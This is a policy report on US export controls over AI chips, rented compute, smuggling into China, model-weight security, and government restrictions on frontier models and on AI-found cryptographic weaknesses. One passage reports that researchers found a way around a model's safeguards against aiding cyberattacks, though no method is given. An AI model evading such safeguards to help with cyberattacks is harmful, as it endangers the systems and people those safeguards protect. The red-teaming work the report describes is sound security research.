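In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exemptions for 18 close allies and caps for many other countries. A customer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

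Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it kept the earlier controls on China (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

This decision accidentally cast doubt on one of the earlier controls, the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign offices. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so exporters asked whether BIS still enforced it. BIS confirmed a year later that it did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and that data centres could keep using them.

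The United States also loosened its controls on some chips. It lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, three months after imposing them, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for chips such as the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, limits that exclude Blackwell chips.

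Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that total shipments to China will stay below half the equivalent American shipments, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The US government also takes a quarter of the revenue. The change has had little practical effect, because China has more or less blocked the H200 to make its companies buy local chips. American officials called the number of Nvidia processors shipped since the change "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026). China's own policy therefore causes at least part of its shortage.

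### Renting chips abroad

The October 2023 rule covered chips intended for Chinese companies outside China but left unclear whether it covered chips that such companies only rented. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted more than $21 billion of investment by large cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It expected much of the computing power to serve Chinese customers, who had reserved it for five to seven years. It considered such contracts legal at the time, even for data centres in the United States.

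On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict such rentals. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. If the data centre will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file reports. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

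The limit applies to the combined power of linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of a Chinese company. The rule can apply to chips that are already installed if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

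The rule has important gaps. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. It does not apply to data centres in the United States, although officials will probably clarify this, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS will consider applications case by case but has not published its criteria, so the rule could prohibit most rentals or allow most.

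Its legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS now says its 2023 rule covered such rentals all along, but it had earlier supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. A company that had relied on the agency's earlier advice would have good reason to dispute the agency's current position.

### What 12 million TPP can train

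Twelve million TPP is the power of about 758 H100s. Each can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If real training achieves 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is

758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the total. The table uses common estimates of the compute that developers needed for some well-known models.

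| Model | Training compute | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | More than 50 years |

Based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, training V3, the model behind R1, would take about five months on 758 chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 32 million, so for a Chinese company to rent a cluster of that size now, its supplier would need a licence.

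The limit is far too low for training a frontier model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000. If they were A100s, as most reports say, their combined TPP was ten times the new limit.

But the limit does not stop anyone from training a model as good as the original GPT-4. If the compute required has fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year since March 2023, as Ho and Besiroglu's estimate for earlier years suggests, 758 H100s could now train such a model in a few weeks. Like the computer limits of the 1990s, this one will not keep a fixed level of capability out of reach for long, but it also restricts large services that run models for many users.

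### Estimates of smuggling

The Washington think-tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On the central estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power in the country. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes detection. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators find about a quarter of it, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

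Epoch AI made one estimate from chips that left legitimate supply chains and another from the number of dealers selling them in China. The two estimates were similar, at 530,000 and 700,000, and Epoch AI combined them. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. The agreement among these figures is limited evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to estimate dealers' sales.

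The supply-chain evidence depends heavily on two cases. The American server maker Supermicro and the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, which totals about 282,000 H100s. Prosecutors have accused people connected with Supermicro of taking part in a scheme in which an intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in 2025. The defendants have not been convicted.

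Trade statistics provide more independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference of more than $3 billion, although customs figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons. Investigators can prove much less smuggling than they have reason to suspect. C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth only $13.4 million.

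### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, which began business in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia's own checks found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Journalists inferred that the other 50,000 might have gone to China, but the shortfall alone does not prove that they did. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports. In November 2026 it promised to cooperate with the authorities and said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*.

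According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025, into possible false statements about server purchases. Chakraborty reports in *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair* that nobody had been charged by mid-November 2026.

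The case became a political scandal when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to an affair with a former head of Megaspeed. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless. On 23 November, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that these were the department's first additions to the blacklist in over a year.

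Some restricted hardware has reached China. In loan documents, Bloomberg found the serial number of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* says it is unclear how the rack got there. Huang had argued that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

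Enforcement in this affair was slow. The American investigation began in 2024, and the blacklisting came at least 22 months later, or more than two years later if officials opened the investigation in the first half of that year. In AI, a follower can catch up with an existing model in much less time.

### How much computing power China has

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s in 2026. ServerNews reports that Chinese companies rent about one million of these abroad. The institute attributes nearly a quarter of the total to rented computing and a fifth to smuggled chips, according to *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* in the Hindustan Times. Before the November rule, the institute expected rented computing to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million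 H100s, out of a total of 8.8 million, by the end of 2027.

Other estimates of the rented share range from a fifth to almost a third. ChinaTalk estimated more than a third in April 2026, but now estimates a fifth after changing its model. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it estimates about a third. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated total compute at 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

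The Institute for Progress also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the same ratio to AI computing power in general, where the American advantage is probably much smaller. Sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100s would be more than 70 million, but Epoch AI put the total from the leading chip designers at about 20 million in the spring, and expects Nvidia to produce 23 million in the whole of 2026.

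According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to match the big American cloud companies. But a few thousand smuggled chips could be enough for an individual developer to carry out an important training run.

### Which models used restricted chips

In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had developed a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called the idea "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

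The following July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Gear Live notes that no court has examined the allegation. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has tried to infer from the models themselves which chips they were trained on. According to ChinaTalk, his analysis suggests that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the developers may have rented the chips, and most lawyers thought that was legal before November 2026. These claims are better evidence that Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips than that any of them broke the rules.

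### The first weeks of the rental rule

Two days after BIS announced the November rule, Martin Lau, the president of the technology company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China". He expected delays to Tencent's Hunyuan models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-east Asia, and that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for chips that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

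Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but may not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing. The largest companies are less exposed because they probably have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and other sources of income.

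These statements are good evidence of a shortage, because executives usually dislike telling investors that their products will be late. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. But a company can blame the rules for a delay that has other causes. Zhipu's model was already due when the rule appeared, so the rule may explain only part of its delay.

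ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could delay the growth of China's frontier computing by about six months. In its model, each additional 10 percent of China's rented computing that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require BIS to stop roughly half of that computing. ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in capability, because developers can distil other companies' models.

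The lag formula also gives a smaller figure, between two and three months, for a developer that loses a third of its computing power while everything else stays the same. To make up for the loss, the developer needs a combined 1.5-fold gain in the efficiency of its methods and chips. The estimate assumes that methods improve sixfold a year and chips 1.4-fold. The delay would be longer for a developer that had planned to rent much more computing power.

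### The case for enforcement and the case against

The case that the controls work is strongest when it distinguishes the written rules from those that officials enforced. CNAS estimates that 90 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024 was not smuggled, even though enforcement was weak. When BIS threatened suppliers with new licence requirements, some stopped deliveries within days.

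The rented computing should also be fairly easy to find. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold 94 percent of the foreign computing that Epoch AI has tracked at sites linked to Chinese customers. One company runs the two largest of these sites and gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. However, much of this computing could continue if BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems generously.

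Chatham House, a London think-tank, argued in April 2026 that companies will find their way around controls that rely on a single chokepoint. The record since 2022 strongly supports this argument. Chinese companies bought the H800 when they could not buy the H100, and the H20 when they could not buy the H800. They also used smuggled chips and then rented computing on a large scale. Now they have a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, which the bank UBS expects to make up nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

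Chinese developers can also make better use of the chips they have. In testimony to a congressional committee, Chan attributed their attention to efficiency partly to their lack of computing power and capital. Distillation is another way around the controls. The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a 13-month lead, and that distillation removes about half of it.

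But buyers who evade the controls can pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled servers, according to Epoch AI. Assuming the same rates of progress as before, doubling a developer's costs adds about four months to its lag. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that limited computing power forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions. A control that many buyers evade can therefore still delay developers, though by much less than one that nobody evades.

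### Why there is no clean comparison

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how China's AI industry would have developed without them. There is no similar country without controls to compare it with. Trends from before the controls are also a poor guide, because the controls began in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush to buy AI chips.

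The restrictions also kept changing. Chinese companies could buy fast chips legally for most of the first year and stockpiled them, so a model released in 2024 may reflect the early rules rather than the later ones. China's own limits on the H20 and H200 later reduced supply at the same time as the American ones. Because of smuggling, researchers also do not know how many chips the controls kept out.

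Unsuccessful orders give some idea of how many chips companies would have bought. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-east Asia. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese companies together rent about that many abroad for frontier work. BIS returned the applications without a decision. But companies may ask for more than they need if they expect to receive only part of an order.

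Heffernan quotes Goldman Sachs projections that the largest American cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026 and China's main ones about $102 billion. If computing power were proportional to spending, the United States would have 7.5 times as much as China even without controls. The estimated gap is 16-fold, which leaves a factor of about two, or roughly four months by the lag formula. This rough calculation compares spending on all equipment with training compute, and Chinese companies might have spent far more if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips. Still, it suggests that the controls are not responsible for the whole gap.

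Comparing Chinese developers with each other may soon be more informative. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on foreign data centres more than other Chinese developers do. If the rental rule has a large effect, their new models should fall further behind after February 2027 than those of developers that train mostly inside China. Moonshot would be the better test, because Alibaba also has its own chips and a stockpile.

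## Attempts to control model weights and research findings

Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but model weights and research findings are information, so followers lack them only as long as their owners keep them secret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall published weights. A leak to a few people is only slightly easier to contain. Barnett writes that authorities might find the recipients but could hardly confirm that nobody had made another copy.

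### The weight control in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put model weights on the American export control list for the first time. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad. American cloud providers were also supposed to be suspicious if a foreign company's American subsidiary hired them to train such a model and wanted to take the weights away.

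The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. For many countries, a company would have needed a licence to send its best model to a single customer, but not to publish it for everybody. The exemption followed older rules on published information and avoided a constitutional dispute over whether weights are speech, which courts have not settled. But it also meant that the rule did not control publication, the quickest way for a capability to spread.

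The threshold was high as well, at about 25 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's R1.

BIS never enforced the weight control, and its November 2026 rule formally repealed it, as Legal 500 reports, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. It would probably have done little against the most determined followers, because leading developers already had no wish to give their weights to rivals and a licence requirement would not have prevented theft. It would mainly have affected where American companies could store their models abroad and how well they had to protect them there.

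### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system in which AI companies would show the government their most advanced models before release. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening.

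Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity specialists made a similar point in an open letter. The government published no evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was.

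On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

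The legal dispute is about whether a company exports a model when it answers a foreigner's question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used its power to tell a single company, by letter, that it needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

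Giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, but someone who uses a model online receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. The department could reply that a user can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the same rules let companies give foreigners in the United States finished software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

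Rozenshtein thinks existing law fits a control on the weights themselves much better. Such a control would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, possibly including some needed to repair the safeguards, but not ordinary users, because the weights of an online model stay on the company's servers.

Critics also objected to the procedure. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the letter as the compulsory preclearance that Trump's order had just ruled out. Just Security questioned why the department had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law authorizing it.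 He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to set the conditions and courts to review the decisions.

By October the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

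The order lasted 19 days and applied to only one American company. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in the same month. The order also cut off people in allied countries who were using the models for defence, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Restricting access to a closed model can prevent its misuse and distillation while the restriction lasts. But if a comparable open model is only months away, defenders who lose access may lose most of their time to prepare.

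### How well laboratories protect weights

A closed model's weights stay scarce only if the developer can prevent theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of security. A company at a given level can probably stop the attacker listed for that level in the table, but not a stronger one.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
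|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | Individual professional | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

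An operation at the fourth level would cost less than training GPT-4, which common estimates put at tens of millions of dollars or more, and training frontier models has since become far more expensive. A state capable of such an operation therefore has a strong financial reason to steal a model instead of training one. Nevo and his co-authors thought companies would need years of work and help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

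When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures at roughly level 3, meant to stop most criminal groups but not a state that specifically targeted the company. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models but did not give a level.

The best-known leaks of model weights did not require a state's resources. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody posted them online. In 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks seem to have come from people with legitimate access, so they are poor evidence of how well a closely guarded model would withstand an outside attack. If an intelligence agency successfully stole a model's weights, the theft might never become public.

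The value of stolen weights also falls quickly. An open model matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index 64 days after Fable 5.1's release, so a thief who took the weights on release day would have had a lead of only about two months on that measure. The lead would be larger with an unreleased model, or with one whose most dangerous abilities open models had not yet matched.

### Unpublished methods and trade secrets

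Developers have become more secretive about their methods too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had started to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. The lag formula gives an idea of what such secrecy is worth. Suppose a secret method reduces the compute needed threefold, while other methods improve sixfold a year and chips 1.4-fold. A follower without the secret catches up after

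ln(3) / ln(6 × 1.4) ≈ 0.52 years,

or about six months. If it discovers the method independently, it catches up sooner.

A finished product shows others that a method works even if the method is secret, as OpenAI's o1 may have done for DeepSeek. A halt in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

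In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while developing business ties in China. The conviction may deter others, but it came more than two years after he finished copying, by which time any useful knowledge could have spread.

Trade-secret law gives much less protection to tacit knowledge. It generally lets employees take their skill and experience to a new job, and California, where many AI companies are based, rarely enforces agreements not to work for a competitor.

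Governments could go further and restrict the research itself. Barnett suggests that they could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, since fairly few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments might not let foreign inspectors into their own secret programmes. If AI systems did most of the research, watching the human researchers would achieve little.

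### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

AI companies have also begun to make discoveries that could be dangerous in themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other improved attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

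Publishing the results let other people check them. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts still have to make sure that it proves the right statement.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept more recent findings secret. While testing unreleased models, they separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and reported them to the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and does not share these weaknesses. According to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the technical director of Britain's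 National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Heise describes a request to limit such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions.

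In a joint statement on 5 December, which OpenAI published, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They did not announce a pause. They argued that testing models before release gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

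The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

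Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument. The evidence would be stronger if they had found the same ones, but they do not say in their statement whether they did. Both companies also have some of the world's best models, so a follower with weaker models might take much longer.

### How long a discovery can stay secret

Two earlier secrets in cryptography lasted about four and sixteen years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a method of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT invented essentially the same method by 1977. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a new cipher knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, but after discussions with the NSA they did not publish it. Academic researchers did not describe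 it until 1990. AI could make both kinds of rediscovery much faster.

A delay of a few months may still be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, within seven months of their statement. By the measures available in 2026, open models were two to ten months behind released closed ones. The weaknesses were found with unreleased models, so defenders may have longer, but many organisations will also take longer than AI companies to replace their encryption. New encryption will not protect messages already recorded, so those remain at risk if the methods become known later.

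Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade people to prepare. Companies need to know that a weakness is serious before they pay for a large upgrade, but every detail that would convince them could also help an attacker. Attackers can already learn from the government's advice that the weaknesses are not in the newer standards.

Keeping a finding among a few people can also cause confusion. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers different results on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, describes how rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before Anthropic published the work on 30 November. A group of respected cryptographers then found that it did not break any standard in practice. Their review calmed the rumours because they could examine the papers. No independent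 group has been able to publicly review the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding.

Governments can keep dangerous details secret without hiding the rules they apply. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that the old export controls published limits on computer speed and encryption keys while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. She proposes a similar approach for AI models, publishing the thresholds for review while keeping the tests secret. That would let companies and Congress see when the government was using its power, though they would still have to trust its judgement of the danger.
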